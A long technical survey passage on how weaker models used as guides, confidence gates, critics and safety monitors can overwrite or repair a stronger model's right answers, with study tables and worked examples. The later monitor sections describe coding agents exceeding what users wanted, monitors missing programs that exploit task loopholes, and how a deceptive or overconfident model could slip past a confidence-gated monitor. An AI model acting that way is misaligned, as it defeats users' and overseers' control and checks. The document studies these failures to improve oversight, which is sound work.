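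Few studies directly measure calibration on disagreements. The nearest practical test is *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), in which small and large models from three companies judged whether students' explanations of mathematics met a criterion. Three human experts also made each of the 2,100 judgments. The software used the small model's judgment when that model stated enough confidence, and the large model's otherwise. This was meant to save money, but compared with using the large model throughout, it in effect lets a confident small model overrule the large one.

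In the table, *discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgment has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agreement with the experts is scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Small model, with large model | Discrimination, all judgments | Discrimination where experts split | Agreement, large model alone | Agreement, combined |
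|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.620 | 0.819 | 0.802 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 0.595 | 0.770 | 0.763 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 0.512 | 0.810 | 0.783 |

No combination beat its large model, and the Gemini pair did measurably worse. Gemini Flash-Lite produced only three confidence values in all 2,100 judgments, nearly always close to 100%, so no threshold could separate its good judgments from its bad ones. Burleigh accepted a small loss of accuracy for lower cost when choosing the thresholds, and stricter ones might have done better.

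Confidence was much less informative on the 10% of judgments on which the experts disagreed. If models also disagree mostly on borderline cases, a good overall discrimination score will overstate how well a gate works. But disagreement between experts isn't the same as disagreement between models, and the majority verdict is less certain to be right when the experts are split.

Small models aren't always worse at judging their own answers. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as larger models' confidence did, and that the most accurate model wasn't the best at this on any of three datasets. A bigger problem is how high their stated confidence is. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median was between 0.80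 and 1.00 for every combination of model and task, however accurate the model was. A threshold of 0.8 would let through at least half of even the worst model's answers. If the confidence ranks answers usefully, an operator can find a better threshold, but only by testing it on questions with known answers.

### Setting a threshold

The operator needs questions with known answers that resemble the real workload, including plenty on which the models disagree. The procedure is then:

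1. Set some of the questions aside for a final test.
2. Run the stronger model on the rest with and without the guide, and record the gate's signal.
3. For each possible threshold, count the overwrites and repairs that the gate would let through. Include the option of never using the guide.
4. Choose the threshold with the best balance, giving overwrites extra weight if they do more harm, and fix it.
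5. Measure the overwrite and repair rates on the questions set aside.

Here are invented results for the earlier guide, with 1,000 questions and a gate that adopts the guide's whole answer when its confidence is high enough:

| Minimum confidence | Overwrites | Repairs | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always act) | 270 | 70 | −200 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 60 | −90 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 48 | −22 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 30 | +8 |
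| 0.97 | 8 | 14 | +6 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold of 0.9 looks best, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 22 about a third of the time. If the proportions stayed the same, the difference would need about 3,100 questions to pass the usual significance test. Picking the best of several thresholds also favours one that happened to do well on these questions, so the final test needs new questions. This bias can be small when there are enough data. When Burleigh repeatedly chose a threshold on four fifths of the judgments and tested it on the rest, the results barely changed.

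Researchers can test every threshold for a gate that acts on whole answers by running each model once and reusing the stored answers. When the gate acts on tokens, they need a new guided run for each threshold, because changing one token alters all the text that follows.

The questions used to set the threshold should include a realistic share on which the models disagree. *SupportCal* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two versions typically disagreed on 29% of questions in a medical test and 47% in a mathematics test. When the researchers used the earlier version's answers to correct the later version's confidence, calibration error was lowest if they included about half of the disagreements, rather than none or all. A threshold fitted mainly to questions on which the models agree may work poorly for those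 on which they disagree.

A threshold can stop working when either model changes. A new guide may attach different confidence to the same accuracy, while a new stronger model changes how accurate the guide must be to improve on it. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its calibration, even within one family, and a model's calibration on one task didn't predict its calibration on another. *Provable Limits* measured how much stated confidence had to be scaled down to match accuracy, with 1 meaning no correction. For the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the value was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions. So the operator should also repeat the test when the prompts, the subject matter or the decoding settings change.

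### CoGATE and the rule it replaced

CoGATE, developed by Hu and colleagues, is a gate on the guide's confidence. A small model trained to write secure code steers a larger code model. The method builds on an older one, CoSec+, which works as follows at each step:

1. The guide draws a token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The software divides the stronger model's probability for that token by the guide's.
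3. If the ratio exceeds 0.3, the software accepts the token. Otherwise, it draws one from the stronger model.

The ratio test is meant to block tokens to which the stronger model gives a low probability. But it divides that probability by the guide's, so a token passes more easily when the guide also gives it a low probability. Suppose the stronger model gives a token a probability of 6%. If the guide gives it 90%, the ratio is about 0.07 and the software rejects the token. If the guide gives it only 10%, the ratio is 0.6 and the software accepts it.

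In the extreme case, a guide that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens picks one at random, and the software accepts it if the stronger model gives it a probability above six in a million. Few tokens pass even this test when the stronger model puts nearly all its probability on one token, so the rule does the most damage when both models spread their probability over many tokens. Hu and colleagues expect this to happen most with unfamiliar kinds of security flaw.

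CoGATE checks the guide's confidence first. If the guide's highest probability is below a threshold, the stronger model chooses the token alone. If it is above, CoGATE applies the old ratio test. A second version replaces the highest probability with a score based on entropy, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for certainty. Raising either threshold blocks more of the guide's tokens, both bad and good.

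The two scales aren't interchangeable. If the software calculates the entropy score over a whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a guide choosing evenly among 76 of them scores 0.6, even though its highest probability is just over 0.01.

### Forks and finished programs

Hu and colleagues tested when the guide's tokens help. The stronger model was StarCoder with 7 billion parameters, and the guide was a 1-billion-parameter version trained for security. The researchers took partial programs that the larger model had written alone, continued one copy of each with a token chosen under guidance and another with the larger model's own token, and compared how often the finished programs both worked and were secure.

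With a threshold of 0.1, guidance did more harm than good on average. It helped at thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.7, and above 0.9 it had no effect because the guide almost never acted. The share of complete programs that were both working and secure also peaked at a threshold of around 0.6.

These are averages, so some tokens accepted at the best threshold may still have broken good programs. Programs also had to be secure to count as successes, and security is the guide's specialty. A token that fixes many insecure programs and breaks a few good ones would therefore count as a benefit.

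HumanEval, which tests only whether programs work, gives a clearer view of the damage. These are the percentages of single attempts that passed:

| Stronger model | No guide | CoSec+ (no gate) | Gate on highest probability | Gate on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 8.3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 17.0 | 14.0 | 13.9 | 17.7 |
| StarCoder 1B | 11.6 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 16.4 |
| StarCoder 7B | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 15.2 |
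| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.2 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 70.2 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 70.9 |

Guidance without a gate lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score by two points, but with either gate the score rose above the original. StarCoder 7B stayed below its original 19.5% with either gate. Without a gate, guidance must have broken at least 15% of StarCoder's working attempts. That minimum was 11% with the gate on highest probability and 22% with the gate on entropy. These minimums include any loss from chance variation.

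How the researchers chose the thresholds may explain part of this. They used held-out data to pick one for each model family that maximised the chance that at least one of ten programs was both working and secure. By that measure, StarCoder 7B improved from 29.6% alone to 32.8% with the guide but no gate, and to 35.2% with the entropy gate. Even on HumanEval, the entropy gate raised the chance of at least one working program in ten attempts from 48.0% to 54.5%, but it made single attempts worse, so a threshold chosen for ten attempts can be a bad one for users who receive only one program.

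The gates did help with the task the guide was meant for. Qwen2.5-Coder alone produced code that was both working and secure in 13.6% of single attempts. That share rose to 16.4% with the guide but no gate, and to 16.6% and 19.8% with the two gates. Whether this gain justifies broken programs elsewhere depends on how much harm a security flaw would do to the operator.

Lowering the sampling temperature concentrates the guide's probability on its most likely tokens, so a gate that uses these adjusted probabilities opens more often. A 60 to 40 split between two tokens at temperature 1 becomes 73 to 27 at 0.4, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.7 even though the guide has no new information. Hu and colleagues found that gating helped less at temperature 0.4 than at higher temperatures, where low guide confidence is more common.

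### What a confidence gate lets through

The gate can still let a confidently wrong guide act. Suppose the guide gives a wrong token a probability of 90% and the right one 10%, while the stronger model gives them 30% and 65%. The gate opens, and the wrong token passes CoGATE's ratio test because the stronger model gave it at least 27%. The chance of writing the right token falls from 65% to 10%.

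A higher confidence threshold may not help, because confidence can be almost the same for right and wrong answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* generally found no clear gap in confidence between them. To stop confident errors, a gate needs information from outside the guide, such as the stronger model's probabilities or a record of the subjects in which the guide tends to fail.

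### Acting only when the stronger model is unsure

Lin and colleagues tested a gate on the stronger model's uncertainty in their study of audio models. The software applied contrastive decoding only when the model's entropy exceeded 1.0, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among two or three tokens. The amateur was the same model with the recording intact and an added instruction such as "Ignore Audio". These are the average accuracies on three groups of tests:

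| Model | Perception, alone → gated | MMAU (speech, sound and music), alone → gated | MMAR (mixed sounds, deep reasoning), alone → gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 69.6 → 76.6 | 67.8 → 64.6 | 45.1 → 39.8 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 75.0 → 73.7 | 62.1 → 63.0 | 48.1 → 48.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 74.2 → 73.0 | 75.0 → 72.1 | 60.8 → 58.3 |

Six of the nine averages fell, three of them by more than chance would easily explain. On MMAR, at least 12% of Qwen's right answers must have turned wrong. Always applying the contrast, with an amateur that received no audio, had raised Qwen's MMAR score to 54.3%.

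This doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the amateur differs as well. A model told to ignore the audio may still use it, and an amateur that does will favour some of the right answers, which the subtraction then penalises. The threshold was also the same for every model and task.

Still, the result shows that acting less often doesn't make guidance safe. The gate opened where the stronger model's confidence was low, and there the margins between tokens tend to be smallest, so a wrong adjustment most easily changes the token. This version also didn't use the plausibility mask, so the subtraction could promote tokens to which the model gave very low probability. Lin and colleagues recommend checking a model's typical errors on a small validation set before using any form of contrast.

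### Adjusting the strength at every step

A gate turns the guide on or off, but software can also vary how strongly the guide influences the larger model. *On Giant's Shoulders* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does this for proxy tuning. At each step, the method measures how far tuning has moved the small model's probabilities. It then tries up to 20 values of the strength α, usually between 0 and 2, and picks the one that would move the large model's probabilities by about the same amount.

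They guided the untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a tuned 1.1-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Large model alone | Guide alone | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength | Right answers overwritten, at least (fixed / adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 6.9 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 0% / 0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 36.4 | 33.7 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 0% / 0% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.1 | 29.0 | 31.5 | 37.1 | 32% / 20% |
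| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.3 | 37.3 | 39.9 | 48.3 | 22% / 6% |

Adaptive strength beat fixed strength on all four tests, but it didn't prevent the losses on TruthfulQA and MMLU, where the guide was much weaker than the large model. The method copies the size of the change that tuning made in the small model, without estimating whether the change is right. If tuning gave the small model a strong but mistaken preference, the method pushes the large model toward an equally strong one.

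On trivia, the guide scored slightly below the large model, but the adaptive combination beat both by at least 17 points. On MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter guide scored 56.2% by itself, and adaptive guidance with it raised the large model's score to 57.2%.

Fan and colleagues also let the software choose among four 1.1-billion-parameter guides, each tuned for a different task and none for MMLU. The large model's MMLU score fell to 44.4%, so guidance turned at least 13% of its right answers wrong. The guides scored between 15% and 26% alone, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. A gate that followed the ideal rule would have blocked all four guides on most MMLU questions.

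### Training the guide on cases it would spoil

Another approach is to change the guide so that it does less damage when it acts. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to give right answers high probability and to spread probability evenly when wrong. This made the small model's confidence a better signal of when a cascade should call the large model.

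The same training should help a confidence gate stop bad guidance, but its target doesn't quite fit a guide. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes, and a guide like that could never correct the stronger model. A guide needs to be confident where it is right and the stronger model is wrong, which requires training examples from both models.

ThinkLogit-DPO, the method that produced Zhang and colleagues' improved guide, uses such examples. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Here each pair held one solution from each model. The large model's was the right one in 11,974 pairs, which represent possible overwrites, and the guide's in 43,209. The researchers trained the guide on 10,000 pairs drawn at random from the whole pool. These are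 the results on AMC 2023, where the large model alone scored 57.2%:

| Pairs used to train the guide | Guided accuracy |
|---|---|
| No such training | 62.2 |
| Both kinds | 63.7 |
| Only those where the guide was right | 57.2 |
| Only those where the large model was right | 51.9 |
| The guide's own right and wrong solutions | 58.8 |

The extra training did more harm than good when it left out the cases where the large model was right. Training only on those cases was even worse, perhaps because the guide lost some of the long reasoning that made it useful. Simply teaching the guide to imitate the large model's correct solutions gave a score of 44.7%.

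The full mixture beat no extra training by only 1.5 points, or about five more right answers in 320 attempts, so the evidence that the method improves on ordinary guidance is weak. The evidence for including the large model's successes is stronger, with a difference of 21 attempts, but none of these figures measures overwrites directly.

The training also carried over poorly to other work. All the pairs came from mathematics, and training on them lowered the guided score on programming problems from 54.1% to 52.4%, though this was still above the 48.3% that the large model scored alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the guide needs training pairs from several subjects. An operator who wants this protection would therefore have to collect examples of the stronger model's successes for each kind of work, and collect them again when that model changes.

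## Giving a weak monitor power over a stronger model's answers

A *monitor* is a model that checks another model's output and can flag, block or change it. Operators often want a small one, because it has to read everything the stronger model writes. The damage from its mistakes depends on what the software does with them.

### From logging to replacing

Here are five powers an operator can give a monitor, from least to most:

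| Power | What happens to a right answer that the monitor wrongly flags | Can it cause overwrites? |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | The user gets the answer as usual | No |
| Flag it to a person | The user gets the answer, perhaps late | Only if the person changes it |
| Ask for a second attempt | The stronger model keeps the answer or drops it | Yes, when the model drops it |
| Block | The user gets no answer | The right answer is lost, but no wrong one takes its place |
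| Replace | The user gets a different answer | Yes, when the replacement is wrong |

If the system blocks every answer the monitor flags, it loses all the right answers flagged by mistake. If it replaces them instead, some of the replacements may be right, but users may not notice the wrong ones as they would a missing answer.

Flagging an answer to a person works only if the person reviews it carefully. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an OpenAI system that shows people only the interactions that look problematic, and reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how many problems the system misses in open-ended real traffic. False alarms make careful review harder. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from safety monitors for AI agents (models that act through software tools) concerned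 safe runs. True and false alarms got similar scores, so a stricter cutoff could not separate them.

People also tire quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with a coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. Each tester saw one plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more prompts. The prompts were routine permission requests, so people might attend more closely to a monitor's warnings, at least while those are rare.

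### A worked example

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the software replaces every flagged answer. The replacement is right 70% of the time when the original was right, and 40% of the time when it was wrong. These are the expected results per 1,000 answers:

| Stronger model's accuracy | Right answers flagged | Overwrites | Wrong answers flagged | Repairs | Net change |
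|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 13.5 | 60 | 24 | +10.5 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 14.3 | 30 | 12 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 14.9 | 6 | 2.4 | −12.5 |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but repairs fall tenfold while overwrites hardly change. It overwrites 1.5% of right answers (5% × 30%) and repairs 24% of wrong ones (60% × 40%), so repairs and overwrites are equal in number when the stronger model's accuracy is about 94%.

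When the stronger model is 99% accurate, 89% of the monitor's flags are on right answers. Replacing flagged answers would then raise accuracy only if the monitor flagged fewer than about 0.8% of right answers while still catching 60% of the wrong ones. Blocking flagged answers would withhold about 50 right answers per 1,000 to stop 6 wrong ones.

### Asking for a second attempt

When the software asks the stronger model to try again, the outcome depends on both the monitor's accuracy and how the stronger model reacts to the criticism. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts for one such case. A 7-billion-parameter critic read a 72-billion-parameter model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems, and the larger model revised those the critic judged wrong.

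| Critic | Overwrites | Repairs | Accuracy | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7-billion model | 12 of 385 (3.1%) | 8 of 115 (7.0%) | 77.0% → 76.2% | 69% |
| Same model, trained to criticise | 10 of 385 (2.6%) | 35 of 115 (30.4%) | 77.0% → 82.0% | 92% |

The ordinary critic's net loss of four answers could easily be chance, but the trained critic's gain is too large to be chance. Nearly all of that gain came from extra repairs. Training barely reduced the overwrites, so the same critic would probably start to do harm if it checked a model that was right 95% of the time.

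The critic wasn't much weaker than the model it checked, at least on these problems, since the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model solves 74.0% of them by itself. A different 7-billion-parameter critic, tuned for long reasoning, did even better, with 37 repairs and 5 overwrites. But it often worked out the right answer and included it in the critique, so the larger model may have copied it.

### Right answers dropped after wrong feedback

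To see how a chemistry model reacts to criticism, researchers told it at three stages of its training that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model dropped 22% to 32% of its right answers and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. When the researchers told it that its answers were right, it dropped 2% to 3% of the right ones. The model could see its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, which may have made the answer easier to give up.

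These rates show how much a monitor loses if it can only object. Suppose the stronger model in the worked example drops 31% of its flagged right answers and repairs 6.3% of its flagged wrong ones, as the chemistry model did after its first stage. If the stronger model is 95% accurate, overwrites stay at about 15 per 1,000 answers, but repairs fall from 12 to about 2. The break-even accuracy falls from 94% to 71%.

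*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that merely asking "Are you sure?" turned 20% of GPT-5.2's right answers wrong, but none of those from models that usually accepted correction. Criticising the reasoning without asserting that the answer was wrong turned few right answers wrong in any model. The paper concludes that stronger models are more vulnerable to the question alone, but it tested only 20 right answers per model, so GPT-5.2's true rate could be between about 6% and 44%.

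Models can abandon right answers even when they have evidence for them. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence along with a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion was worded as if from a confident assistant, the model Nemotron lost 102 right answers and gained 18, a net loss of 16 percentage points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, the net loss was 33 points for Nemotron and 13 points for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI.

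Gpt-oss answered 468 questions correctly without a suggestion, but failed to answer 67 of them correctly when given one. It adopted the suggested answer in only 19 of those 67 cases and declined to answer in another 34. An evaluator who counts only the cases where the monitor's mistake appears in the output would therefore miss most of these failures.

Letting the stronger model reason before it responds to criticism may help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that reply length determines whether pushback makes a model give in or correct itself. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict which wrong answers the model would change. When they cut replies short, the probe also helped predict which right answers the model would drop, beyond what the model's confidence alone could predict. When the model had room to reason, the probe added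 nothing. So a model limited to short replies seems to change its answers because of a general tendency to do so, while room to reason may let it judge whether the criticism is correct.

Training a model to resist pressure isn't a complete solution. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between dropping a right answer when a user objects without new information and correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Training that reduces the first behaviour can also reduce the second, so an operator who trains the stronger model to keep its right answers could also make it keep wrong ones that the monitor would have helped it correct.

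### A critic that only suggests a direction

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak critic only has to suggest a direction for revision, such as a missing condition or a boundary case to check, and the stronger model then revises its answer. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right. Every answer goes through this process, so the critic doesn't flag any.

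| Test | Stronger model, with critic | Alone | After revision | Right answers overwritten, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Phi-4 14B, critic 3.8B | 50.5 | 52.0 | 95% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4 14B, critic 3.8B | 61.6 | 72.1 | 45% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3 8B, critic 1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 35% |

All three averages rose, although the AIME critic alone solves only 40.0% of the AIME problems. The AIME gain is two problems out of 60, and the GPQA gain is about three questions. Jin and colleagues don't report overwrites, and the limits in the last column are too loose to show whether overwrites were common.

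The experiment also lacks a control run in which the stronger model revises its answer without a critique. The IFEval results suggest that the second attempt itself mattered a lot. Jin and colleagues reused bad critiques, choosing ones that had turned a right answer wrong wherever they could find them. Even then, the stronger model produced at least one right answer in sixteen attempts for 88.0% of the tasks, compared with 77.8% when it worked alone.

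On GPQA the quality of the critique mattered more. By the same lenient measure, the model solved 83.8% of the questions on its own, 83.3% with the bad critiques and 92.4% with the best ones. With four attempts, the bad critiques lowered the share solved from 74.7% to 68.2%. A vague critique can therefore do harm. Jin and colleagues identified the bad critiques by checking the answers, so an operator can't pick them out in advance.

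### How often weaker monitors raise false alarms

A weak monitor can fail by accepting almost everything. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check mathematical proofs step by step, Claude Sonnet 4, a relatively weak verifier, marked the great majority of steps correct. It raised few false alarms but couldn't find the errors in stronger models' proofs.

More capable verifiers can raise more false alarms. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of the correct steps in GPT-5's. If the software flags a solution whenever the monitor rejects any step, an independent 15% chance of a false alarm at each step would cause it to flag 80% of correct ten-step solutions.

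Rates for whole answers vary just as much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a language model that rejected 16.2% of right answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. It also cites a 7-billion-parameter reward model that rejected 39.2% of right answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, though the wrong answers in that test were artificial. The 5% false-alarm rate in the worked example is therefore optimistic for some real monitors. With the language model's rates and the same quality of replacements as in that example, the break-even accuracy would be 85%.

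The example also keeps the catch rate at 60% as the stronger model improves, which is probably optimistic. Zhou and colleagues explain that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch because it is more likely to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Weaker models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. If the monitor in the example caught only 17% of wrong answers, as one of their verifiers did with a strong model, the net loss at 95% accuracy would be about 11 answers per 1,000 instead of 2.

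Zhou and colleagues found that more capable verifiers were more accurate on hard mathematics problems, but accuracy levelled off at about 65% on a balanced measure where guessing scores 50%. Better access to evidence may help more than greater capability. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code.

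The monitor also doesn't have to decide every case. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that if a weak checker is well calibrated, the best policy is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores and send the rest to a stronger check, such as a person or a program that runs tests. But a well-calibrated monitor can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 95% of the time, a monitor that gives every answer a 95% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, even though right and wrong answers get the same score.

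### Who decides when the monitor acts?

The confidence gates described earlier can also protect right answers from a monitor. In the example of the stronger model with 99% accuracy, suppose the gate lets the monitor act only on the 50 answers in 1,000 about which that model is least confident. If those include 7 of the model's 10 errors, the monitor will cause about 0.6 overwrites and 1.7 repairs, for a net gain of about one right answer instead of a net loss of 12.

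This gate relies on a signal from the model that the monitor is supposed to check. If training has left the stronger model prone to giving some harmful answers confidently, the gate will stop the monitor from correcting exactly those answers. Ordinary overconfidence has the same effect, even if the model isn't deceptive. But if the operator removes the gate, the weak monitor goes back to overwriting right answers. So an operator who doesn't trust the stronger model can't safely use its confidence to protect its right answers.

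One way to reduce the conflict is to gate only the powers that can cause overwrites. The monitor can still read and log every answer, however confident the stronger model is, because logging changes nothing for the user. If reading everything costs too much, the software can send the monitor a random tenth of the confident answers. A fault that affects 30 such answers then has a 96% chance of appearing in the sample. The monitor still has to recognise the fault, and by then users will have received most of the faulty answers, so sampling can't replace blocking when a single failure could be disastrous.

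### Spotting errors and spotting harm

A good reply to the case against weak monitors is that factual accuracy and safety are different tasks. A small model that can't check a proof may still recognise a command that deletes a database. And a missed harm may do far more damage than a lost answer, so a monitor that makes many mistakes can still be worth having.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor built on this principle. It judges the riskier actions of a coding agent, such as running shell commands, in these steps:

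1. A fast check by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
2. If that check flags the action, the same model reasons about it before deciding.
3. If it still objects, the software blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for a safer route.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

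The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the reasoning step cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. These miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

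This monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or confidence, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. When Anthropic also gave the monitor the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the monitor did worse on the cases where the agent overreached. So withholding the stronger model's reasoning doesn't always weaken a monitor, though it would if the monitor were checking a mathematical proof.

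Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, a monitor with these error rates would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. About 98% of its blocks would be false alarms, but blocking would still prevent more harm than it caused if a dangerous action were more than about 48 times as harmful as a needless block. That condition is easy to meet here because the agent usually needs only one retry after a needless block. OpenAI uses a similar reviewer for its coding agent Codex, and reports that after a rejection the agent finds an acceptable solution more than half the time.

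Human review, the alternative to a monitor, may also be worse than it seems. In the study of paid testers, the testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89%. Anthropic made the monitor the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026 but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

A wider test, *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), supports the distinction between the two tasks, with some qualifications. It gave 22 models 3,010 examples of good and bad behaviour to judge. The monitors missed open safety violations least often and were much worse at noticing when a misleading cue had led a model from a right answer to a wrong one. But they also raised the most false alarms on the safety examples when asked to quote evidence of wrongdoing. Models that missed less bad behaviour tended to raise more false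 alarms.

A monitor trained to spot one kind of harm may still miss another. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor on insecure code, its miss rate on similar code fell from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of the good examples. But the trained monitor missed 86% of the programs that cheated by exploiting loopholes in the task. An operator therefore has to test a safety monitor on each kind of harm that matters.

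The two tasks also overlap. A wrong drug dose is both a factual error and a danger to the patient, and a monitor can't catch it without the right dose to compare against. It may also flag a correct but unusual dose, and replacing that answer could cause the harm the monitor is meant to prevent. When safety depends on getting the facts right, it makes more sense for a weak monitor to send the answer to an expert than to change it.

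### Training on weak labels

A weak model can also damage a stronger model's knowledge by supplying the answers it trains on. Researchers who train models this way hope for *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which the stronger model learns the task without learning the weak model's mistakes. If the weak model mislabels a question that the stronger model already answers correctly, the stronger model may learn the error, which lasts after the weak model is no longer used.

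Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, skip the weak label when the stronger model probably knows the answer. They first train a classifier, using other questions with known answers, to predict whether the stronger model will be right. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the stronger model trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

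They tested this with a 14-billion-parameter model and labels from a 1.8-billion-parameter one:

| Test | Weak model | All weak labels | Selective labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 83.8 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 78.9 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 79.1 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

Selective labels recovered roughly a quarter to half of the accuracy lost by using weak labels instead of correct ones. Without the classifier, the gain on CosmosQA disappeared, and the gains on the other two tests shrank by less than half. These averages don't show how many right answers the weak labels had turned wrong.

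Jin and colleagues also used their critiques for training, keeping only those that led to a correct revision. This removes critiques that turn right answers wrong, but it requires knowing the correct answers. On held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth.

Both methods depend on questions that people can already mark. Lang and colleagues found that their classifier still helped when trained on a different subject. But it uses the stronger model's internal state to determine when to ignore the weak supervisor, so it raises the same problem of trust as a confidence gate. If the classifier wrongly predicts that the stronger model's answer is right, that model will train on its own mistake.
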